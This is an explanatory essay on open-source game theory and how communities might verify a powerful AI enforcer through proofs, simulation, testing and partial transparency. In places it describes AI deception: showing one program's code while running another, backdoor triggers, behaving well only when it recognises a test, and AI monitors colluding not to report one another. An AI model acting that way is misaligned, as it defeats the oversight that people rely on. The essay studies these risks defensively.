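Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The work covers the proof system, the limited version of Löb's theorem, the argument about DUPOC and CUPOD, and every pairing of twelve programs. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings and proved how the outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved problem.

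AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the project's roughly 159,000 lines. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the agents. But it cannot check whether the definitions mean what the researchers intended. A sceptical reader still has to examine ten definitions and trust the existing library of formal logic on which the project builds. An enforcer could supply a proof of its own good behaviour to be checked in the same way, and a community would have to read only the statement proved and the definitions behind it.

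The project also corrected a mistake that shows how easy it is to misread a short program. Critch and colleagues had described DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Their answer to an exercise marked "easy" was that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large *k* it defects against every program.

This happens because, in logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If DIMCID proves its condition, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the condition true whatever the other program does. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID can therefore prove the condition, so it defects. An enforcer might have a reasonable-sounding rule to withhold protection from any community that it can prove would betray it if protected. If a programmer wrote that rule using the logical "if", the enforcer would withhold protection from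 everyone.

The nine unsettled pairings involve proofs that a search has failed. When a program looks through every proof of up to *k* characters and finds nothing, a proof of that failure may need more than *k* characters, and nobody knows how many more. This affects PrudentBot, which has to show that FairBot-like programs fail to find a proof about DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot with such a limit, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself is one of the open questions.

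### Trust on proof and trust until disproof

A community deciding whether to accept an enforcer could follow DUPOC and refuse unless it finds a proof that the enforcer will keep the rules, or follow CUPOD and accept unless it finds a proof that the enforcer will exploit it. As before, exploitation gives the community −*L*.

| Enforcer's published program | Community that demands proof | Community that trusts until disproof |
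|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a short proof | Accepts, gets 3 | Accepts, gets 3 |
| Honest, with no short proof | Refuses, gets 1 | Accepts, gets 3 |
| Exploits, with a short proof | Refuses, gets 1 | Refuses, gets 1 |
| Exploits, with no short proof | Refuses, gets 1 | Accepts, gets −*L* |

The two policies differ only when the community can't settle the question within its limit. Demanding proof then lowers the community's payoff by 2 if the enforcer is honest and raises it by 1 + *L* if the enforcer is not. Trusting until disproof is better only if the share of honest enforcers among these unsettled cases exceeds the threshold from the enforcer game, which is very high when exploitation would be catastrophic.

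Enforcers will also respond to the policy. If a community trusts enforcers without proof, an exploitative one can hide its intentions behind a calculation too long for the community to follow. Demanding proof gives an honest enforcer a reason to write a program that is easy to prove things about. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC rewards this kind of legibility, because it doesn't cooperate with code too tangled for it to analyse, even if that code would have cooperated.

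Requiring a proof also makes repairs easier than requiring an exact match does, because the community can accept any new version that comes with a valid proof of the same promise.

However, an enforcer that can see this policy might punish it. Duclaux and colleagues test a program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC. An enforcer could likewise publish a program that keeps the rules for every community except those that ask for proof. Those communities would refuse and get 1 while their more trusting neighbours got 3, so each would be under pressure to stop asking.

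Löb's theorem matters less here than it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the enforcer's program keeps the rules for any community that accepts, a direct proof is enough. Circular proofs become useful when each side's conduct depends on the other's. For example, an enforcer might agree to stop searching a community's laboratories if it can prove that the community's own AI will never build a banned weapon. That AI might refrain only if it can prove that the enforcer will stop the searches, so without Löb's theorem both might wait for ever.

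A proof of cooperation also doesn't guarantee fair terms. Barasz and colleagues note that when a game has several possible bargains, programs like FairBot offer no way to choose among them.

Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version of DUPOC. It looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. If *q* is at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.996 when *q* is 0.998.

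### Finding a proof that is short enough

The version of DUPOC that Critch and colleagues wrote out tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. Their code uses 100 different characters, so there are 10⁴⁰ strings of length 20. A computer checking a billion billion strings a second would need about 300 trillion years to try them all, and useful proofs are much longer than 20 characters. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what their programs would do, because running the searches would be impractical.

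Critch and colleagues reply that programs don't have to search this way. If DUPOC tries the right proof first, it finishes in a fraction of a second. The enforcer could therefore attach a proof to its program, and the community would only have to check it, which takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. This answers the objection about searching, but somebody still has to find the proof.

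Finding a proof could take a lot of work. The 159,000 lines of Lean concern programs only a few lines long. About 96,000 of them establish one general fact, that the proof system can verify its own proofs using limited resources, and later projects could reuse this work. But a real enforcer would be far more complicated than DUPOC, and if it is a trained network, its developers may be unable to prove much about it.

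It would also be much harder to state what they should prove. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single letter in the program's output. Proving a promise not to exploit a community would first require a precise definition of exploitation.

### Relying on the proof system

Every guarantee about DUPOC assumes that its proof system is sound. An inconsistent system would contain a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DUPOC would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0. When *P* is a contradiction, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Communities therefore have to accept the axioms on other grounds, such as mathematicians' long experience with them.

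A bug in the proof checker is probably a bigger danger than a flaw in Peano Arithmetic. A powerful enforcer that wrote its own proof could look for such a bug and exploit it. Communities should therefore choose the checker themselves, and could run the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

When a community is only deciding whether to accept an enforcer, only the community needs a proof system that is sound. If each side's conduct depends on a proof about the other, both sides need one, and each system must be able to reason about the other's proofs. Critch and colleagues argue that any sufficiently general reasoner could meet these requirements, even without using formal logic. It would need to represent numbers and computations, derive some beliefs from others, and reason about how much effort a derivation takes. They do not show that any existing AI system does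 this reliably enough for the theorems to apply.

Like the results about exact copies, the theorems assume that each program reads the code that will actually run. Barasz and colleagues list this perfectly reliable exchange of code among the artificial features of their setup. If an enforcer showed DUPOC the text of CooperateBot but ran DefectBot, DUPOC would find a valid proof, cooperate, and get 0, while the enforcer would get 5.

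## Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. This needs no proof, so it might work even on a trained network that nobody can prove much about. The obvious rule is to run the other player's program and copy its action. If only one player uses this rule, it works well, because the other player gets 3 for submitting a program that cooperates and 1 for submitting one that defects. But if both use it, Player 1's program simulates Player 2's, which simulates Player 1's, and so on, so neither ever returns an action.

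Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stopped this regress with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other player's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

### How the coin ends the loop

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. At every level, the program has a 1 in 20 chance of cooperating without simulating the other, which ends the chain of simulations. Every level above copies that cooperation, so both players always get 3. A chain averages (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations, or 20 program runs including the original, and about one chain in 170 goes past 100 runs.

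A program that always defects gains only slightly from the coin. It gets 5 when the coin makes its opponent cooperate and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε = 1.2, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. A program that defects one time in ten also gets less than 3, averaging about 2.91. With these payoffs, no rate of defection does better than always cooperating as long as ε is at most one third.

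| ε | Average number of program runs | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 |

A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but takes longer to run. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked whether all this simulation was wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested a shortcut. A program that recognises its opponent's design could draw the number of levels of simulation at random and work out the result without running them. This requires understanding the other program, so it wouldn't help with an opaque one.

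The design resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the coin corresponds to the first round, and the later rounds happen only in simulation.

Oesterheld showed that the simulating program also cooperates with FairBot, which relies on proofs. FairBot can prove that the simulating program will copy whatever FairBot does, and from this it can prove, by Löb's theorem, that the simulating program will cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change before it cooperates too. It has to accept a proof that the simulating program is very likely to defect against DefectBot, because that defection happens only with probability 1 − ε.

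Unlike PrudentBot, the simulating program cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld tells Filan why this may be wise. A player could choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent that meets CooperateBot might then be in a simulation that the second program is running to test whether it cooperates. An enforcer facing a community that couldn't defend itself would have the same reason for restraint if it thought someone might be testing it.

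### One enforcer and many communities

Oesterheld's program may never finish when each player has to simulate two others. If each run starts two new simulations with probability 0.95 and stops with probability ε = 0.05, simulations start faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for small ε the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5 per cent here.

Their solution makes all the simulations stop together. Each program reads from a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. If that is the fourth number, the program acts as if it were in round four of a repeated game. It simulates every player in rounds one to three by giving them the same list with the first few numbers removed. The simulated programs do the same until they reach round one, where they act without simulating anyone. The list a program receives doesn't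 show how many rounds come after its own, so the program can't detect that it is being simulated.

If all the players share one list, these programs can sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem that gives each player more than its minimum, for any number of players. They can also sustain outcomes that need a shared lottery, such as firms taking turns to enter a market. The programs must store and reuse simulation results, otherwise their average running time is infinite. The players must also agree on the list and on ε. Kovarik (2024) studied a more centralised arrangement, in which one device simulates all the players together.

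Sharing random numbers makes it harder for an enforcer to surprise people. Oesterheld mentions a player that has to choose a password. If it used the shared list, others could predict the password by simulating the player, and the scheme could only punish them for using the password. Similarly, if an enforcer used a public list of random numbers to choose which laboratories to search, others could predict the searches. If it used private random numbers instead, the programs in this construction would punish it.

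Without a shared list, some bargains fail because the players can't coordinate their punishments. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. They get 10 each if all cooperate, but a pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a pirate who runs off, but if two pirates each hire one, all three pirates get 9.

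Suppose Pirate 1 steals with probability ¾, and each of the other two hires a lawyer if it sees a theft in its own simulation. Each sees a theft with probability ¾, independently of the other and of what Pirate 1 really does. Both hire a lawyer in 9/16 of cases, and Pirate 1 then gets 9. In the other 7/16 it gets 14 if it steals and 10 if it doesn't, or 13 on average. Its average across all cases is 10.75, which is more than the 10 it would get by never stealing. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

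Communities that could resist a treacherous enforcer only by acting together are in much the same position as the two honest pirates. They could agree on a public source of random numbers, or share their simulation results before deciding whether to accept.

The prospects are better when punishments work separately. Another game in the paper resembles an enforcer with two communities. A community that cooperates gives all three players 3, and one that defects takes 8 for itself. The enforcer can fine one community 3 and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

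Oesterheld's original program can't sustain this, because the enforcer would be able to simulate only one community at a time. If that community defected, the enforcer couldn't distinguish a first defection from retaliation against the other community. The newer programs check all the simulated rounds, so the enforcer can fine whichever community defected first. Defecting gains a community an extra 5, but it then loses 3 to the fine and 3 more because the other community stops cooperating. With ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at least 5.7 per defection, even without a shared list.

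Cooper and colleagues extend this result to every game in which a player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from each player's action. But the enforcer's honesty is an assumption of this particular game, because the enforcer has no action that raises its own payoff.

### When only the community simulates

In the enforcer game, the community can do all the simulating. Cooper and colleagues analyse a similar game, in which Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2. If Player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and Player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1 simulates the program twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times.

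With only one simulation, a program that kept everything a quarter of the time would earn Player 2 an average of $2.25, more than the $2 from always sharing. Running two independent simulations removes this advantage at every rate of cheating.

One simulation is enough to make cheating unprofitable in the enforcer game. If the enforcer exploits with probability *q* and the community accepts only after one honest simulation, the enforcer's average payoff is 3 − 2*q*². An enforcer that cheats one time in ten still gets 2.98, only 0.02 less than if it never cheated. But a community that would lose 1,000 by being exploited needs the chance of exploitation to be below 0.002. It would take about 1,500 honest runs in a row to make a rate that high implausible, because an enforcer with that rate would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a player who is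 the only one simulating could run 10,000 simulations.

### Testing a system that nobody understands

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof. Large neural networks are the clearest case, because an inspector with a copy of one can run it without understanding how it works. A community could also run the same tests on a repaired version, although the old results would not automatically apply to it.

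Testing a real enforcer would be harder than the theorems suggest. In a program game, the simulated program and the real one both take the other players' code as input. A real enforcer would respond to camera images, messages, and years of its own memories, and the community would have to fabricate these to test it.

Communities could invent scenarios in which betrayal is possible and see what a copy of the enforcer does. For instance, they might feed it reports that an epidemic has left a small community with valuable mines undefended, and that its neighbours are at war and won't notice if someone seizes the mines. If the copy seized them, the communities running the test would have a strong reason to refuse the enforcer. If it left the mines alone, the testers would learn how it acts in this scenario and perhaps in similar ones. Two AI systems that couldn't interpret each other's weights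 could test each other in the same way.

The 1,500 honest runs are convincing only if the tests resemble the situations the enforcer will face, and the most important of these may be the hardest to include. An enforcer might keep every rule until no coalition could remove it, and nobody has records of such a world to build a test from. Or someone might have trained it to turn against a community when it receives a particular 30-digit number, which testers would have almost no chance of guessing.

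Communities can make better use of a limited number of tests by concentrating on situations where betrayal would bring the most gain or do the most harm. They could also pay rivals of the enforcer's developer to look for scenarios in which the enforcer misbehaves. The tests could still miss rare triggers for misbehavior.

### An enforcer that recognises the test

A treacherous enforcer could also pass every test by behaving well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a transcript from a test as more likely to be a test than a transcript from real use about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges.

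Testers could still catch an enforcer that recognised tests imperfectly. If it mistook one test in a hundred for reality and cheated each time, 300 tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. But it could protect itself by cheating only when it was almost certain that the situation was real.

Testers could make that certainty harder to reach. They could replay genuine records of the enforcer's work to a fresh copy and change only the last few messages, so that nearly everything the copy saw was real. Inspecting the network's internals might also show whether the copy had recognised the test.

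An enforcer that can never be sure it isn't in a test may hold back in reality too. Suppose it has a chance to exploit and thinks it is in a test with probability *t*. If it exploits in a test, the community refuses and the enforcer gets 1 instead of 3, while exploiting in reality gives it 5 instead of 3. It should hold back if *t* is above one half. If exploiting in reality gave it 100, *t* would have to be above 0.98. This uncertainty therefore deters petty theft much better than it deters a takeover, and it deters neither if a simulated copy doesn't care what happens to the real enforcer.

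A powerful enforcer could also remove the doubt, for example by waiting until its surroundings contained something the testers couldn't fake, such as the answer to a calculation far too large for their computers.

### What the tests would cost

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes simulation as more intuitive than proof but warns of long running times. Running times would be worst for a weak community, because it would have to run a mind much larger than any of its own. If the community and the enforcer simulated each other with ε = 0.05, the community would have to run the enforcer about ten times on average to choose one action.

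Testing the enforcer thoroughly would take much longer. Suppose the enforcer uses a thousand times as much computing power as the community owns. The community would need about six weeks to reproduce one hour of the enforcer's thinking, and 171 years to run 1,500 tests that each cover an hour. It could shorten the tests, but then it would learn little about plans that take the enforcer days to form.

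Several communities could pool their computers and share the results, if they trusted each other enough to run the tests together. They could also insist on an enforcer small enough for them to test, though it might then be too weak to enforce the rules. The enforcer could offer to run the tests on its own machines, but they would then have to trust it to run the right program and report the results honestly.

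## Language models and neural networks as players

Theorists wrote the programs in the last three sections by hand and kept most to a few lines so they could prove theorems about them. A real enforcer's program would be much larger and would probably include a trained network. Researchers have recently begun using language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code, to write the programs for these games. Others have trained small networks to play the games directly.

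### Predicting what a program will do

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can work out another player's strategy from its code. Its benchmark, SPARC, uses 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. A model reads one program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the program gives the correct answer.

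The researchers also disguised the programs. In one version, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy, with meaningless labels. In another, they scrambled nearly every name in the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the twelve models they tested.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
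| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The models achieved these scores when they reasoned step by step before answering, which helped a great deal. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. The models were worse at classifying programs that made random choices.

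The best models lost only a few points when the names in the code were scrambled, so they must have been following its logic. But scrambling names is a mild disguise, because it leaves that logic intact. SPARC's question is also narrow. A program counts as cooperative even if it cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh, or if it spares unconditional cooperators and attacks everyone else.

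A community would need a more reliable reader than this. Suppose that half of the available enforcers are honest and that a model classifies 88 per cent of each kind correctly. After a favourable verdict, the community should be 88 per cent sure that its enforcer is honest, but it needs to be 91.3 per cent sure if it would lose 20 by being exploited. Favourable verdicts from two models would make it 98 per cent sure if the models made their mistakes independently, but models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher because they are better at programming.

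### Programs that language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight language model, play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each player wrote a plan in English and then turned it into a Python program. The two programs received each other's code and played ten moves of a simpler game. Before writing its next program, each player saw the code its opponent had just used and the results so far.

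The two simpler games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the other player takes one, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The researchers told some players only to maximise their own payoff. Cooperative players also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and deceptive players had to use deception, including misleading code, when it gave them an advantage. Another language model, GPT-4o, then labelled the tactics in each program. By these labels, the deceptive players attempted exploitation most often and also used feints, which other players rarely used. The cooperative players mostly wrote defences. One deceptive player in the Coin Game simulated its opponent's likely reply to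 each possible move before choosing its own.

The deceptive and purely self-interested players exploited cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging for a community that has to read an enforcer's program. However, both players were the same model, so the deceiver was no more capable than its victim, whereas an enforcer might be a much better programmer than anyone the community could hire to read its code.

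Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change if the more successful kinds of player spread. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested players always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. They describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but these are weaker than the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem because the calculation only allows a player to switch to one of the other two kinds, while a real defector could submit any program.

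It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs analysed their opponents' code much less after the first round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on versions of tit for tat, which doesn't need the opponent's code. That strategy probably appears often in language models' training data. It would give a community little protection once its enforcer was too strong to remove.

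Each player could read the other's whole program, but not the model that wrote it or the plan that the model had drafted in English. GPT-4o received the plan to help it label the tactics. A community reading an enforcer's program would be in the same position as the players. It might understand the program perfectly without knowing why the author chose it or what the author would write next. In these games the author could replace its program after every round, so anything its opponent learned from the code could soon be out of date.

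### Cooperation based on a single number

Neural networks could play by reading each other's weights instead of writing programs. This is difficult, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, because at least one of the two networks has to take in a network as large as itself or larger, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Hutter (2020) had earlier avoided this problem by giving the players Oesterheld's simulating program with a few adjustable settings. These players failed to find cooperation when each simply learned the best response to the other, and found it only with methods that take account of how the other player is learning.

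Oesterheld and colleagues asked how little the players need to know about each other. In their games, a player learns only one number, which measures how much its policy (its rule for choosing an action) differs from the other player's. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the players might estimate it from knowing that the same code base produced them both.

In a simple example, a player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects gives itself 1. Two cooperators therefore get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a threshold. It then observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player, and cooperates if this total is no greater than its own threshold.

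If both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose Player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more. The gap is now 0.1, so Player 1 cooperates 80 per cent of the time and Player 2 cooperates 90 per cent. Player 1 gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from Player 2's, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

The players must not be too forgiving, though. If both set their thresholds at 1.2, Player 1 could lower its own to 1, defect a fifth of the time, and still receive Player 2's full cooperation. An enforcer could exploit a community in the same way if the community tolerated larger differences than its measurement error required.

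Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with the right measure of difference between the players' policies, a single number can support the same bargains as full access to the other player's program. In their proof, the measure returns 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, and the players punish each other whenever they see a 1. The players therefore don't need to read each other's policies, but they must trust whoever computes the number to examine both policies and report the result honestly.

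### Networks that learned to cooperate with similar ones

To see whether networks could learn this kind of cooperation, Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are both complicated functions that a network has to learn. A player can also choose something in between. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. They measured the difference between the two networks by comparing their outputs on sampled inputs and adding some error.

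The networks then took turns adjusting their weights to do better against each other. In all 26 runs that started from random weights, they failed to cooperate, and their average payoff was about −5.26. Cooperating with similar players improves a network's payoff only if the other player does the same, and a network is very unlikely to arrive at such a rule by chance.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. In 26 of the runs, the networks still cooperated to some extent after training against each other. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players usually ended up with almost equal payoffs.

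The result is fragile, however. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but quickly unlearned part of that cooperation when they began to adapt to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that learning to recognise random networks may not prepare a player for a trained network that is uncooperative.

A community that compares networks by their average outputs could also miss a rare but dangerous difference. Suppose an enforcer's network behaves like an approved one in all but one situation in a million, and in that situation the enforcer seizes power. The average difference would be close to zero, and measurement error would hide it.

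### How strongly each player has to respond

In both sets of runs, the outcome depended on where the networks started. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculated the point at which learning turns towards cooperation in a simpler model. Each player chooses a number between −5 and 5, called its parameter. Its probability of cooperating depends on its own parameter plus γ times the other player's:

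probability of cooperating = σ(own parameter + γ × other's parameter).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives one half at 0, nearly 1 for large positive numbers and nearly 0 for large negative ones. The coupling γ sets how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other player's parameter. When γ is 0, neither player responds to the other, as in the ordinary game.

Each player learns by repeatedly adjusting its own parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both parameters start at 0 in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, so that each player cooperates half the time. If Player 1 becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate, its average payoff falls by 0.015, because defecting yields 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. But raising its parameter also makes Player 2 γ percentage points more likely to cooperate,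 and each of those points raises Player 1's average payoff by 0.035. Player 1 therefore gains from raising its parameter if 0.035γ is more than 0.015, which means that γ must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43.

For any such game, let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting alone and *S* from cooperating alone. The threshold is then

γ\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

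provided that the denominator is positive. When Todorov and colleagues simulated learning in four games with many values of γ, the players turned to cooperation close to the predicted point in each. A harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 3, 2 and 0, raised the threshold to 5/7.

Crossing the threshold starts players moving towards cooperation but doesn't guarantee they will stay there. At γ = 0.7, two players whose parameters have both reached 5 almost always cooperate and get about 3 each. If one then lowered its parameter to about −4.7, it would cooperate only 23 per cent of the time while the other still cooperated 85 per cent of the time, raising its own average payoff by almost 1. At γ = 1.5, no such change would raise a player's payoff, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

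Assuming this strong coupling means assuming much of what an enforcer would have to prove. At γ = 1.5, a player's behaviour depends more on the other player's parameter than on its own, so a player facing an opponent at 5 will cooperate at least 92 per cent of the time whatever parameter it chooses. Neither player can choose to ignore the other and defect. A community would first need some assurance that the enforcer's behaviour depends on the community's in this way.

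Todorov and colleagues then replaced the fixed formula with one that includes a small neural network. Near the starting point, the outcome depends on how strongly a player responds to the other's parameter relative to its own, and this ratio has to exceed the same threshold γ\*. When the players also learned the formula, those that started with a ratio of 1.5 reached cooperation, but those that started with no response to either parameter did not reliably do so. The network had only four hidden units, and the researchers ran five trials per condition, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

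Oesterheld and colleagues' networks also needed a cooperative start. Selfish training alone therefore seems an unpromising way to get an enforcer that keeps its bargains, even if everyone can see its parameters. Its developers would have to build in conditional cooperation and then check that later training hadn't removed it.

### Seeing part of the other program

Most people who deal with an AI system know something about it but can't see all of it. Besides the work in Lean described earlier, Duclaux and colleagues extended the program game to such cases. Each program receives a belief instead of the other player's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted, and gives higher probabilities to programs that resemble the one actually submitted.

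Each player's program considers every candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, which the researchers call its caution. With a caution of 0.8, for instance, it must assign a probability of at least 80 per cent to facing a program it would cooperate with.

They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete identification). The signal makes it hard to tell apart programs that act alike in one version, and programs with similar code in the other. They tested both versions with a library of eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, and Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

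| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 0.8, with the signal based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, even when cooperation was possible.

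These exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold at each level of caution.

Caution corresponds roughly to how sure a community needs to be of its enforcer. A community that would lose 1,000 by being exploited needs to be 99.8 per cent sure. In this model, that level of caution would probably require almost complete transparency. Partial insight helps communities more when they have less to lose. It also carries a risk, because a DUPOC that acts on a belief can be wrong about its opponent, which can then exploit it.

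### Information that reveals nothing about behaviour

Whether information about a player reveals its behaviour matters more than how much information there is. Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial transparency leaves a game's stable outcomes unchanged if each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but produces the same signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection. They give the example of a player that can tell when it is being tested. A community might learn who built an enforcer, how large it is and what language its code is written in, and still have no more reason to trust it.

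Suppose that in the enforcer game, the community refuses any enforcer that an inspection flags as exploitative. The inspection flags exploitative enforcers with probability *d* and honest ones with probability *f*. An honest enforcer gets 3 − 2*f* on average, and an exploitative one gets 5 − 4*d*. Honesty has the higher average payoff if *d* is greater than (1 + *f*)/2. An inspection with no false alarms therefore has to flag more than half of exploitative enforcers, and one that flags a fifth of honest enforcers has to flag more than 60 per cent of exploitative ones. If the inspection can't distinguish the two kinds, *d* equals *f* and the condition can't hold.

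### When one player is far stronger

Most of these experiments and theorems concern two players with the same options and payoffs, and some of the results depend on this symmetry. For certain symmetric games, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium based on similarity is unique and gives both players the same payoff, if the measure of difference meets some natural conditions. The proof works because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other player's policy. A community couldn't use a copy of its enforcer's policy, because it has no army to command and no rules to enforce. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an equilibrium that favors the enforcer.

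Similarity between an enforcer and a community may also be the wrong thing to measure. A community wants an enforcer that resembles a policy all the communities have approved. If the enforcer resembled the community instead, the community would have to worry about what happens to communities that are different. A mediator could measure similarity to the approved policy, but the result would be meaningful only if the communities already understood that policy.

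In the enforcer game, only the community needs to be able to inspect the other player's program, the enforcer's. But this helps only if the enforcer cares how the community responds. In the model of Todorov and colleagues, selfish players cooperate because changing their own parameter changes how the other player treats them. An enforcer too strong for the community to hurt loses this incentive, however well the community can inspect it.

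Communities might try to restore some balance by dividing enforcement among several AI systems and having each report the others' abuses. The results above would apply more directly to these systems, which would be more nearly equal, but cooperation between them could be harmful. Duclaux and colleagues wrote with this danger in mind. In their experiments, mutual cooperation stands for collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, and more transparency made it easier to sustain. If the communities published every enforcer's program in full, the enforcers could read one another's programs too, and might use them to agree not to report one another.

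## Disclosure by an enforcer with secrets to keep

Publishing an enforcer's whole program would also help the people it needs to catch. Suppose the enforcer of a weapons ban finds bomb factories by looking for buildings that use too much electricity. A community that read this in the program could spread its factory across fifty ordinary houses. Rivals could also learn from the program how strong the enforcer is and where its defences are weak.

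An honest enforcer may therefore have good reasons for secrecy, but a dishonest one would give the same reasons.

### Gaming a published test

Bank regulators have argued about this problem for years. The US Federal Reserve's stress tests use models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. In a 2016 speech quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), Fed governor Daniel Tarullo warned that if the Fed fully disclosed its models, banks would take risks in areas the test captures badly. The Fed's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) nevertheless recommended publishing the models for comment. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr, another governor, objected that banks would game the test and that it would become an "ossified exercise".

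An earlier case gives his objection some support. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* reports that in 2002 a US regulator began stress-testing the government-sponsored mortgage companies. The law required it to publish its model in full, and its tests never exposed the companies' massive capital shortfall. Economists quoted there suggest that this requirement may be one reason the regulator's approach stayed static. The failure may therefore have been due as much to an outdated model as to gaming. An enforcer that published its detection methods would have to keep changing them.

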